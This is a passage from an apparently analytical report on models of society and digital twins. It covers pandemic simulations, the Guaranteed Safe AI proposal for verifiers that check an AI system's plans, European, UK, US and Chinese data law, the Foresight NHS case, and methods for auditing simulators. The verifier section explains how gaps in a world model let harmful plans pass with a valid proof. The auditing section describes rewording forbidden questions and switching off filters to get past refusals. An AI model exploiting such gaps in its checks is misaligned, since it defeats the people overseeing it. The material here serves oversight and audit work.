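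*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) found that the model could magnify uncertainty in its inputs by up to 300% and that it described later data poorly. These serious weaknesses matter less because the main conclusion had a large margin for error. Hospitals would still have run out of beds even if the model had overstated the need for them sevenfold. Kennedy's advisers had no such margin, since an error about one state could have reversed their recommendation.

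Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the lockdown. In November 2025 the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure also comes from a model, so it isn't independent evidence of whether modelling is useful.

Cornell University provides a smaller but clearer example of a simulation that changed a plan. In the summer of 2020, the university had to decide whether to teach in person. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (Frazier, Cashore and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. The team expected thousands of students to return to their rented rooms in the town even if teaching was online, and the university would then have had less power to make them take tests. In the team's main scenario, there were about 7,200 infections with online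 teaching and about 1,250 with in-person teaching and frequent testing.

Cornell reopened, and only a few hundred people became infected that autumn. This supports the decision, although the forecast was too high and nobody knows what would have happened with online classes. The model's result depended heavily on one assumption about behaviour, how many students would come back, which the university could check by asking them. Neither the Imperial nor the Cornell team needed a digital twin of any named person.

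### Checking an AI's plans against a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and other AI safety researchers propose using world models to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Before an AI system acts, a separate program called a verifier checks its plan. The verifier needs a world model that predicts the plan's effects and a safety specification that states precisely which effects are unacceptable. It approves the plan only if it can prove that the plan meets the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below a set limit.

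Suppose an AI system sets a pharmacy's prices, and its specification allows no more than 1% of patients to stop treatment because of a price change. The developers aren't sure how patients respond to prices, so they supply three plausible models. For one proposed increase, the models predict that 0.5%, 0.8% and 4% of patients will stop treatment. A cautious verifier rejects the increase because it breaks the limit in one of the models. If all three models had left out patients who share a prescription, the verifier could have approved a harmful increase with a valid proof.

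Physics supplies much of the world model for a factory machine. An AI system that sends messages, sets prices or advises ministers affects the world mostly through people's reactions, so its verifier would need a model of society. Any difficulty in predicting what people do would then weaken the safety proof. People may also change their behaviour once they learn which actions the verifier permits. Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to predict everything, because it could give wide ranges and the system could refuse whatever might be dangerous. But a system that is unsure about people may end up refusing most useful actions.

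Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme looked for early applications in more limited settings, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can write down most of the relevant rules. In late 2025 ARIA shifted its focus from training new AI systems to mathematical tools for modelling and verification. Such tools could make critical infrastructure safer without simulating a population.

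A verifier that predicts which plans affecting a whole society would harm people could also predict which harmful plans they would accept without complaint. Anyone with unrestricted access could use it to search for those plans, so the developers would have to restrict access to it as carefully as they restrict the AI system it checks.

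## Checking the model against the law

In Europe, a company that wants to build twins from its own customers' records, as some of Simile's clients do, has to ask whether the model involves personal data, whether the company collected that data for this purpose, and whether any law forbids or restricts what it plans to do with the answers. The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, and Britain kept a close copy of it after leaving the EU. The United States and China have quite different rules.

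### Is personal data involved?

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an assessor has to consider every means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and time involved. If nobody can reasonably trace the data to a person, the data are anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply.

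Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are harder to classify. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had passed the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. The Court held that such data may be personal for the agency but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way of identifying the people. However, the agency still had to tell people who would receive their data at the time it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them.

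Suppose a pharmacy sends coded refill histories to a simulation company and keeps the key that links the codes to customers. The GDPR may not apply to the company, but the pharmacy still has to tell its customers about the transfer. Whether the GDPR applies to the company also depends on how much it would cost to identify the customers. An AI agent can now identify who wrote some anonymous texts for a few dollars, so a vendor should have to show that such an agent can't identify people from its data.

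In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for a company that can't identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient could. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that this went further than the Court had. The member states' negotiators then dropped the new definition from their draft. The definition can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states both adopt it, so an assessor should work from the existing definition and the Court's judgment.

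British courts have faced a similar question. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) describes a cyber attack on the retailer DSG, in which attackers took transaction details from more than 5.6 million payment cards but could not identify the cardholders. A tribunal concluded that the data were therefore not personal, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in 2026.

A further problem is that a model's weights may hold traces of its training data. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from the model itself, or obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident. The Board gave no number for "insignificant". If a model were trained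 on records of 57 million people, an attack that worked on one person in a million would expose 57 people. A model designed to supply information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous.

Hamburg's regulator had argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, since their weights contain only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. On that view, a person's right to have data erased would apply to the training files and the outputs but not to the model. The Board instead requires a case-by-case assessment, with evidence such as the results of simulated attacks.

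The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar position in October 2026 after examining ten large AI developers. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, a model may fall under data protection law if the personal data embedded in it could let someone single out a person, link records about them or extract the data. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices are technically hard to reconcile with the law, and has raised this with the government. Developers still can't use a model's complexity as an excuse to ignore people's rights.

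Even if a model is truly anonymous, the GDPR applies when its operator enters a real customer's record, because both the record and the resulting prediction are personal data.

### Twins, invented people and inferences

A digital twin built from an interview is personal data for anyone who can link it to the participant. A synthetic population built only from published totals normally isn't personal data, because no record relates to a real person. The GDPR probably doesn't cover the synthetic records in MatrAIx, but it may cover the records derived from real people if someone could reasonably match them to those people.

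An inference about a real person is personal data, even if it is wrong. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data include opinions and assessments about someone, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. But in *YS* (2014) it had held that the legal analysis in a residence application was not the applicant's personal data, and that data protection law was not a means of checking whether officials had reasoned well. People can therefore often find out what a company has inferred about them but have much less power to dispute the reasoning behind those inferences.

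Some inferences receive stronger protection. The GDPR prohibits using data that reveals health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court extended this rule to information that reveals such a fact indirectly. An official had to publish the name of a spouse or partner, which could disclose the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and may be for somebody else. A pharmacy therefore can't avoid the stricter rules by arguing that its inference is only probable.

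The law is less clear about how weak a clue can be and still count as data on political opinions. An operator that knows who someone's friends are may have a 70% chance of guessing that person's vote. If every such clue counted, most social media data would need special protection. But if only near-certain clues counted, an operator could legally target people by their inferred politics by keeping its model slightly inaccurate.

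Legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the law should regulate the inference itself. Their proposal covers inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify and affect important decisions. Before using one, the operator would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person the inference is about could then challenge it.

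Suppose an insurer wanted to refuse cover to everyone a model like life2vec flagged as likely to die. Under the proposal, it would have to defend using salary records to predict death and disclose that about two in three people flagged in the researchers' test survived. Companies could object that "reasonable" is vague and that detailed explanations might expose trade secrets, but a regulator would struggle to judge the insurer's decision without this information. The proposal is not law, though the GDPR's fairness and accuracy requirements support parts of it.

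### Did the operator collect the data for this purpose?

Under purpose limitation, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR lists what to consider: the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for those people and the safeguards. A pharmacy has a fairly strong case for using refill histories to send reminders, but a weak one for using them to find customers who will tolerate a higher price. Bonagiri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Diego, their imaginary patient. They argue that his clinic's model shouldn't move from simulating treatments to classifying him for an insurer without new justification, review and consent.

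Besides a compatible purpose, the operator needs a lawful basis for using the data. Many companies rely on their "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that they need the data and that people's own interests don't outweigh theirs. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the regulator expects developers to consider less intrusive options such as synthetic data, and is unlikely to accept a broad aim like "improving AI products". For a twin-builder, one less intrusive option is a shorter interview. A company using health data needs one of the special exceptions as well as a lawful basis.

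The GDPR is more lenient toward scientific research, presuming that reuse of data is compatible with the original purpose if researchers apply suitable safeguards. Narrower limits in other laws or agreements still apply, which is the main difficulty in the Foresight case.

### Foresight and the pandemic records

On 15 April 2020 two bodies representing Britain's family doctors, the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners, backed a national collection of GP records. NHS Digital's *Transparency notice GPES data for pandemic planning and research COVID-19* calls the collection a tactical solution for the emergency period. NHS Digital, which later became part of NHS England, promised to share the data only for the coronavirus response. The collection was to end with the emergency, which was then expected to last until 30 September 2020, though NHS Digital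 could extend that date.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London then trained Foresight, which predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes de-identified data on about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types from November 2018 to December 2023. The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure research environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to either.

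The team announced the project on 7 May 2025. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre involved in the work, said that the data had become available for COVID-19 research and that the researchers were exploring a wider scope. But the testing already went beyond COVID-19 research. Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, said in The Independent's *AI model being trained with NHS data from 57m people* that the team was also testing predictions of hospitalisation, death within a year and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, called the data "anonymised", but "pseudonymised" would have been more accurate because each patient's records remained linked under a code.

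Within a month, the doctors' joint IT committee objected that nobody had told it about this use of GP records. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on 4 June that NHS England had paused the project at the committee's request while its data protection officer reviewed it. The committee also asked NHS England to refer itself to the regulator. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, said that GPs are legally responsible for these records and wanted to be sure that nobody was using them beyond their agreed scope (RCGP, 2025). In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, she added that losing patients' trust would undermine AI's potential benefits.

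NHS England replied that approved researchers had done the work in a secure environment, under an agreement that the GPs' own advisory group had reviewed. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a different advisory group's meeting on 12 June, shows that the GPs' group did discuss the agreement twice, in June 2020 and July 2021. But Foresight began only in 2023, according to the privacy campaign group medConfidential, so the GPs' group had reviewed the wider research programme before this project existed.

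NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025) records both the pause and a bar on starting new projects under that agreement. A week later, the data advisory group considered the last eight projects already waiting for approval. All eight needed a COVID-19 purpose because they would use the pandemic GP records. The group supported four and declined to support the other four. One of the rejected projects would have simulated how doctors detect and manage disease of the aorta, with implications for "post-COVID policy". Most members thought its scope was too wide. By that standard, a model tested on more than 1,000 conditions would be hard to justify.

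In July medConfidential complained to the regulator. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that a purpose approved for an emergency in 2020 could not cover the training of a general model from 2023. It also disputes the claim that researchers had stripped out all personal information, because the dates of a woman's three births would almost certainly be unique to her and would lead to the rest of her record. The arithmetic supports this, since Foresight's period of just over five years allows more than 350 million combinations of three births at least 300 days apart, many times the number of women in England. An attacker would still have needed access to the secure environment, which is a strong safeguard but doesn't make the data anonymous.

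The complaint to the regulator overstates one point, that the advisory group did not support "the majority" of the later projects. The minutes show an even split. Its point about the weights is stronger. According to medConfidential, the researchers had not assessed how they would prove that the model contained no personal data. Without that assessment, nobody could safely have let the model leave the secure environment.

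The public has learned little about the outcome. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the research team has released a preprint without results from the secure environment, because the team had not asked for any to be checked before the pause. The group also writes that nobody has submitted the project for approval and that the investigation report doesn't appear to be public. This latest known account of the case comes from the complainant.

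The government has since widened the permitted uses of the GP records more openly. In October 2025 Pulse's *Government poised to allow GP patient data access beyond ‘pandemic only’ scope* reported fears that practices would keep telling patients the data were for the pandemic only. The BMA wanted the new purpose explained to practices and kept separate from the old one. NHS England's *GP data for Consented Research Service* explains that, under legal directions issued in 2026, approved studies may use the records of people who have explicitly agreed to take part. Those directions wouldn't cover Foresight, which used nearly everyone's records. Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, warns of a further proposal to shift control over patient records from clinicians to politicians. If ministers controlled the records, doctors might no longer be able to insist on a pause.

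Even a finding that NHS England broke the law might not lead to the model's deletion. The regulator earlier ruled that London's Royal Free hospital trust broke data protection law by giving Google DeepMind 1.6 million patient records. It required the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. Opinion 28/2024 gives EU regulators a range of options for a model trained on unlawfully processed data, from a fine to an order to erase the model.

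### Profiling and automated decisions

The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Most digital twins of real people fit this definition. Profiling is lawful if the operator has a legal basis for it, but people can object. If someone objects to profiling for direct marketing, the operator must stop.

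Article 22 adds a stricter rule for decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An operator may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review it. European regulators consider the effect of a personalised price significant if the price is high enough to keep someone from buying a product, as could easily happen with a medicine.

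A vendor can be making an automated decision under Article 22 even if it only supplies a score and its client decides how to act on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued otherwise after a bank refused a woman a loan. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have avoided Article 22, and the woman could not have got an explanation of the score from the bank, which hadn't calculated it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells predictions of which patients will stop treatment, if clinics or insurers routinely follow them.

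In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check rated her finances inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the company had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the operator claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh the person's right to an explanation against the operator's interest in secrecy.

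This requirement may be hard to meet with simulators built on language models. An operator could change one fact in a customer's profile, run the twin again and report the difference. But Özkan found that irrelevant changes to his prompts shifted the average answer more than relevant ones did. If a customer's twin behaves like that, "you would have qualified with a higher income" may accurately describe one run but poorly explain the decision.

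Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. It allows significant automated decisions on most lawful bases, provided people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health and other sensitive data.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and fines have been possible since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the bans matter most for models of society.

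| Banned practice | What an assessor must establish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, or exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Lawful persuasion and ordinary advertising remain legal |
| Social scoring | Someone scores people or groups over time by behaviour or personal traits, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment | The treatment must be unjustified or disproportionate, or occur in a context unrelated to the data |
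| Predicting crime | The system assesses a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits | Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |

Because the ban requires significant harm, it doesn't cover most of the persuasion described earlier. A campaign that uses a simulator to choose its best advertisement probably doesn't break the ban, even if the advertisement changes many votes. A seller might break it by identifying patients in financial distress and frightening them into buying an unnecessary treatment. Raising a price for someone who can afford it isn't prohibited manipulation, although EU consumer law generally requires online sellers to tell buyers when a price has been personalised automatically.

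The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. A landlord who refused tenants because a model rated their friends as unreliable would risk breaking it. A bank that assesses a borrower's debts to decide on a loan normally wouldn't, because the debts are relevant to the decision.

The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions about people, so a police force may still forecast which streets will have burglaries, unless the system in effect judges the people who live there. A European force would probably break the ban if it copied Xinjiang's rule about unusual electricity use to predict who would offend. It could, however, use AI to help assess evidence that already connected a particular person to a crime.

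The Act also lists "high-risk" systems, a category between banned and ordinary uses, which need risk management, documentation and human oversight. These include systems for credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who receives public benefits. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

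The list also includes systems intended to influence votes, except those whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. A chatbot that argues with voters would be covered. A simulator that helps staff choose which message to send may fall within the exception, although it could affect far more people. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, partly fills this gap. It prohibits online targeting that uses profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, and allows other targeting with personal data only if people explicitly consented to that use.

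### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent, but it has a dozen exceptions. One allows any "routine use" that the agency has announced and that is compatible with the reason for collecting the record, so agencies have considerable freedom to decide which disclosures are allowed. The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, which excludes many of the people immigration officials are trying to find. A separate, stricter law protects the confidentiality of tax records.

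Governments can avoid much of this by buying commercial data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a phone company. Agencies have maintained that they may buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban this, but the Senate didn't.

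HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, partly settles whether a pharmacy chain such as CVS Health may build twins from its customers' records. A pharmacy may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and its own healthcare operations, which include improving quality. It normally needs a customer's written authorisation to sell them or use them for marketing. HIPAA no longer applies to records once the pharmacy has removed 18 kinds of identifier or an expert has certified that the risk of identification is very small. A simulation company could therefore obtain detailed histories without asking any patient, and pseudonymised records that still cause legal difficulty in Europe might be freely usable in America.

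Some state laws go further. California's privacy law expressly covers inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can generally ask to see these inferences, even if the business generated them internally from public information. From January 2027, Californians will also have the right to be notified, to get an explanation and, with exceptions, to opt out when businesses use automated technology in place of human judgment for important decisions such as loans or jobs. Washington's *My Health My Data Act* (2023) covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as a pregnancy inferred from shopping. New York requires many sellers to disclose when they set a price using an algorithm and the customer's personal data.

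American regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms developed with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

The text of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 resembles the GDPR. It requires a clear purpose, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and lets them refuse fully automated decisions. It also prohibits companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices, whereas EU law mostly requires disclosure. A Chinese shop that charged loyal customers more because a model predicted they wouldn't leave could therefore face a more direct legal challenge than a European one.

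The law gives much less protection against the state. It covers government bodies, but they can process data without consent to carry out their legal duties and may withhold notice if giving it would impede them. No independent authority supervises these bodies. A right to an explanation would be of little practical use to someone flagged by the police platform in Xinjiang if the same authorities decided whether to provide one.

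### Where the law has gaps

Data protection law protects individuals, so it may not cover predictions about groups. Suppose a pharmacy's model, built from anonymous statistics, predicts that people in one district will pay almost anything for a medicine. The pharmacy can raise its price there without using data about any customer. Discrimination law may help if the district is a proxy for ethnicity or another protected characteristic, but it seldom covers people who are merely poor or far from another shop. The same gap affects people who refuse to give data. They can object when a company applies a pattern to their own records, but they can't stop it learning the pattern from their neighbours.

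National security is a wider exception. The GDPR doesn't cover activities outside EU law, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. So a security service could use a kind of simulation that would be illegal for a police force investigating burglaries. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a government orders telecom companies to retain or hand over customers' data. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights also apply to the security services, though people who don't know that a model describes them can rarely bring a case.

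Research exemptions are easier to defend, because projects such as life2vec would be much harder without them. But the GDPR defines research broadly enough to include privately funded work, and British law now states that commercial research qualifies. The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A company may therefore build and test a model under research rules before deciding what to sell. It has to meet the ordinary rules once it puts the model to use, but by then it has learned from the research and has a strong financial reason to find a lawful basis.

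Finally, much of the law applies to decisions, while many models of society only inform them. If a council drops a subsidy because a simulator predicted that few patients would stop treatment, Article 22 doesn't apply, because the council made no automated decision about an individual. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that harm can begin before any decision, when people start to trust a model's inference about someone's mind. Diego's therapist may treat him differently because of a prediction without making a formal decision that he could appeal.

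The SCHUFA judgment covers cases where a score largely determines the result, but the Court didn't say how often a person must depart from a score before the decision counts as human. If a caseworker approves 995 of a model's 1,000 recommendations, the model may be very good or the caseworker may not be checking. An assessor can tell which by inserting some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the caseworker rejects.

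## Auditing a model of society

An audit checks an operator's claims about a model against evidence that the operator did not select. Suppose a city council has bought a simulator with a digital twin of each of its 200,000 residents. The council says that it uses the simulator to plan bus routes and clinics, that the forecasts are accurate, and that nobody can ask about a named person. An auditor could test these claims in six steps:

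1. Fix the scope and write down the questions the audit has to answer.
2. Trace the data from the residents to the model.
3. Repeat the accuracy and exposure tests on samples the council did not choose.
4. Put forbidden questions to the system, such as who in a district would join a protest.
5. Read the log of questions that staff have asked.
6. Follow a sample of answers to the decisions they influenced.

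An audit that stops after the fourth step can establish what the simulator is able to do, but not how the council has used it.

### Fixing the scope and tracing the data

The audit should cover the council's accounts, the vendor's test servers and any results that staff have exported to spreadsheets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, warns against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from one component. For example, a language model that refuses to discuss named residents offers little protection if the vendor's engineers can search the database behind it.

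The auditor should ask questions that the council could fail, such as "Can any employee obtain a list of named residents ranked by likely behaviour?" rather than "Does the council respect privacy?" The auditor should also state which version of the system the answers apply to. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, such as when the vendor switches to a new language model.

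Luo and colleagues propose a document that would give an auditor specific claims to check. In a "simulation development and deployment report", Luo and colleagues want developers to answer these questions:

- Who built the simulation, how, and whom did they consult?
- How did they validate it, and why is that enough for the population it represents?
- Who should interpret the results, and how should people use them?
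- Where have people used it, and what succeeded or failed?

Developers would update the report whenever they took on a new client or problem. If the twins predicted bus use well and clinic visits badly, the next council considering buying them could learn that from the report. The official record would also name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. The commissioning body would not control the validation. Luo and colleagues want developers to check predictions about marginalised groups against what those groups report, since historical records may reflect past discrimination.

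It would help if the report also gave the number of runs behind each published result, so that readers could tell whether the council had picked one it liked. But developers would write these reports themselves, so an auditor should treat every answer as a claim to test. Luo and colleagues expect even voluntary guidelines to have some effect, because so far few people build or use policy simulations. Such guidelines seem less likely to affect companies and security services, which seldom have to explain their decisions in public.

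To trace the data, the auditor can pick 50 residents at random and follow their records through every file, prompt and backup. The auditor can also trace 50 statements in the twins back to their sources, which may reveal data that the council never mentioned. Another test is to add an invented resident who is easy to recognize, such as a beekeeper with nine sisters, and later search for her in places where the data shouldn't be. Finally, a volunteer can ask to withdraw, and the auditor can check which copies of their data are deleted.

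### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by how much of a system and its history an auditor can examine. Applied to a model of society, their categories look like this:

| Access | What an auditor can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Test accuracy, compare matched profiles, ask forbidden questions | Facts the system holds but does not reveal in its answers |
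| Some internal numbers ("grey-box") | See how probable the system rated each possible answer | Most of the internal activity |
| Internal activity and weights ("white-box") | Train probes, change the activity, fine-tune the model to predict something new | Where the data came from and who asked what |
| Records of training and use ("outside-the-box") | Trace data and consent, read internal test results and the log | Whatever the operator did not record or has removed |

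*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit, because they provide direct evidence about the system and an auditor can easily repeat them. But Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on untested inputs. If an auditor wants to show that a chatbot doesn't pander to users' politics, queries can only provide examples in which it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if none of the classifiers the auditor tried could tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, although a better classifier might still succeed.

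Fine-tuning is especially useful for auditing a model of society because it shows how easily someone could add a new prediction, as life2vec's builders did for personality. With the consent of a few thousand volunteers, an auditor could measure how many examples the council's model needs to predict, for example, union membership. If 500 are enough, any employee who can survey 500 people could add that prediction.

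Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with flaws in the AI system itself. An auditor who is more worried about what the operator does should usually ask for the records if they can't also have the weights, because the weights don't show what staff have asked the system.

Operators object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. Auditors can run their tests through a remote interface without copying the weights, or work on the operator's premises. They can also develop tests on a mock version of the model and have the finished tests run on the real one. For a model of society, the mock version could contain only invented residents.

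Auditors also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the research group Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If residents answer the same questions two weeks apart, an auditor of the council's twins would need more than a week just to measure retest agreement.

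### Repeating the tests and asking forbidden questions

If the council supplies 500 "typical" residents for the accuracy test, it may leave out those whom the model predicts badly. The auditor should draw names from an independent list, ask for their consent, and have the vendor freeze the model and hand over its predictions before the survey begins. With 400 participants, the margin of error on a single question is about five percentage points. For a group of only 40 participants, it is about 15 points, so the auditor needs to recruit extra people from any small group that the council's decisions affect. People who refuse may be less predictable than those who agree, so the auditor should report how many refused.

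For the exposure test, the volunteers tell the auditor facts that they never gave the council, such as their religion or a past illness. The auditor then checks how often the system can infer these facts and compares that with how often a simple guess would be right.

The auditor should ask many versions of each question the system is supposed to refuse. If it refuses to list likely protesters, the auditor can ask about one household at a time, request a "civic engagement score", or ask which residents resemble twenty known activists. The auditor should try the same questions through the website, the programming interface and an administrator's account. A refusal may come from a filter that somebody can switch off, so the auditor should record who can do that and test the system without the filter. The auditor must also keep the questions secret before the test, because Casper and colleagues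 warn that developers who know them can change those particular answers without fixing the underlying problem.

If the system refuses 300 versions of a question in a row, the auditor can't conclude that it will refuse 99% of future attempts. That conclusion would hold for attempts drawn at random, but a determined employee would keep rewording the question until one version worked.

### Reading the log

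Suppose the log contains ten million questions, and the auditor draws 3,000 at random and finds no misuse. If a share p of all the questions were misuse, the chance of drawing none would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of questions drawn. But 0.1% of ten million is 10,000, enough to ask a forbidden question about one resident in twenty. Detecting rarer misuse takes far more reading:

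| Abuses among ten million questions | Random questions to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 295,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 million |
| 1 | 9.5 million |

These figures assume that the reader recognises every abuse. If the reader notices only 60% of them, finding none in a sample of 3,000 is compatible with nearly 17,000 abuses in the whole log. The auditor can measure how many the reader notices by mixing known examples into the sample. A language model could read the whole log, which would remove the sampling error, but it could still miss abuses or flag innocent questions. If it flagged one innocent question in a thousand, people would have about 10,000 false alarms to check.

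Targeted sampling selects questions that are more likely to be abusive, such as those that name a person, mention protests, cover a very small area or were sent at three in the morning. Suppose the log contains 500 abuses, and a targeted search picks out 20,000 questions that include 400 of them. An auditor who reads a random 3,000 questions from the whole log has a 14% chance of finding any abuse. Reading a random 3,000 of the 20,000 would turn up about 60 abuses.

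The targeted sample can't show how much abuse the search missed, so the auditor should also sample the rest of the log. If the auditor samples 1,500 questions from each part, each targeted question represents about 13 others in that part, and 30 abuses among them would suggest about 400 in that part. If the 1,500 from the rest contain no abuse, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rest holds fewer than about 20,000 abuses. Zheng and colleagues use similar weighting to correct their simulated totals, dividing each checked agent's error by the known probability of selecting that agent.

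Staff can avoid the terms that auditors are likely to search for, and some abuse is visible only across many questions. An employee might ask whether each of 900 households would attend an evening meeting about a planned incinerator. Each question looks like event planning, but together the answers form a list of likely opponents. Auditors should therefore group questions by account and project and read some of these groups from beginning to end.

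### Following answers to decisions

An auditor can't tell from a question alone whether its answer harmed anyone, since even a harmless-looking question may have led to someone losing a benefit. For a sample of answers, the auditor should therefore find out who received each one and what they did next. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that logs should make this possible by recording the data and model version, the instructions, the stated uncertainty, the permissions, any human approval and how the institution used the result. In Diego's case, the clinic should be able to tell whether the model influenced a change of treatment and whether he had a chance to dispute its inference.

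The auditor should also pick decisions and trace them back to the log, because a sample drawn only from the log will miss any decision that has no entry there. Suppose the council's benefits office made surprise visits to 40 households in one week. If the log contains no question about those households and staff can't explain how they chose them, the staff may have used another source or questioned the model without leaving a record.

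### Rights of access in Europe

Most audits of AI companies depend on the company's permission. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, instead gives some researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can study public data such as posts and likes, and can also request internal data if a national regulator has vetted them. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, internal data include what individual users saw and the results of tests on algorithms. These results could let researchers measure a platform's performative power directly.

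The right has been hard to use. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025, and the Irish regulator rejected the application about 80 working days later for failing five of the seven requirements. The researchers worked full time at two universities but failed to prove their status because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They also hadn't sufficiently justified the data they wanted or shown that they could keep it secure. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

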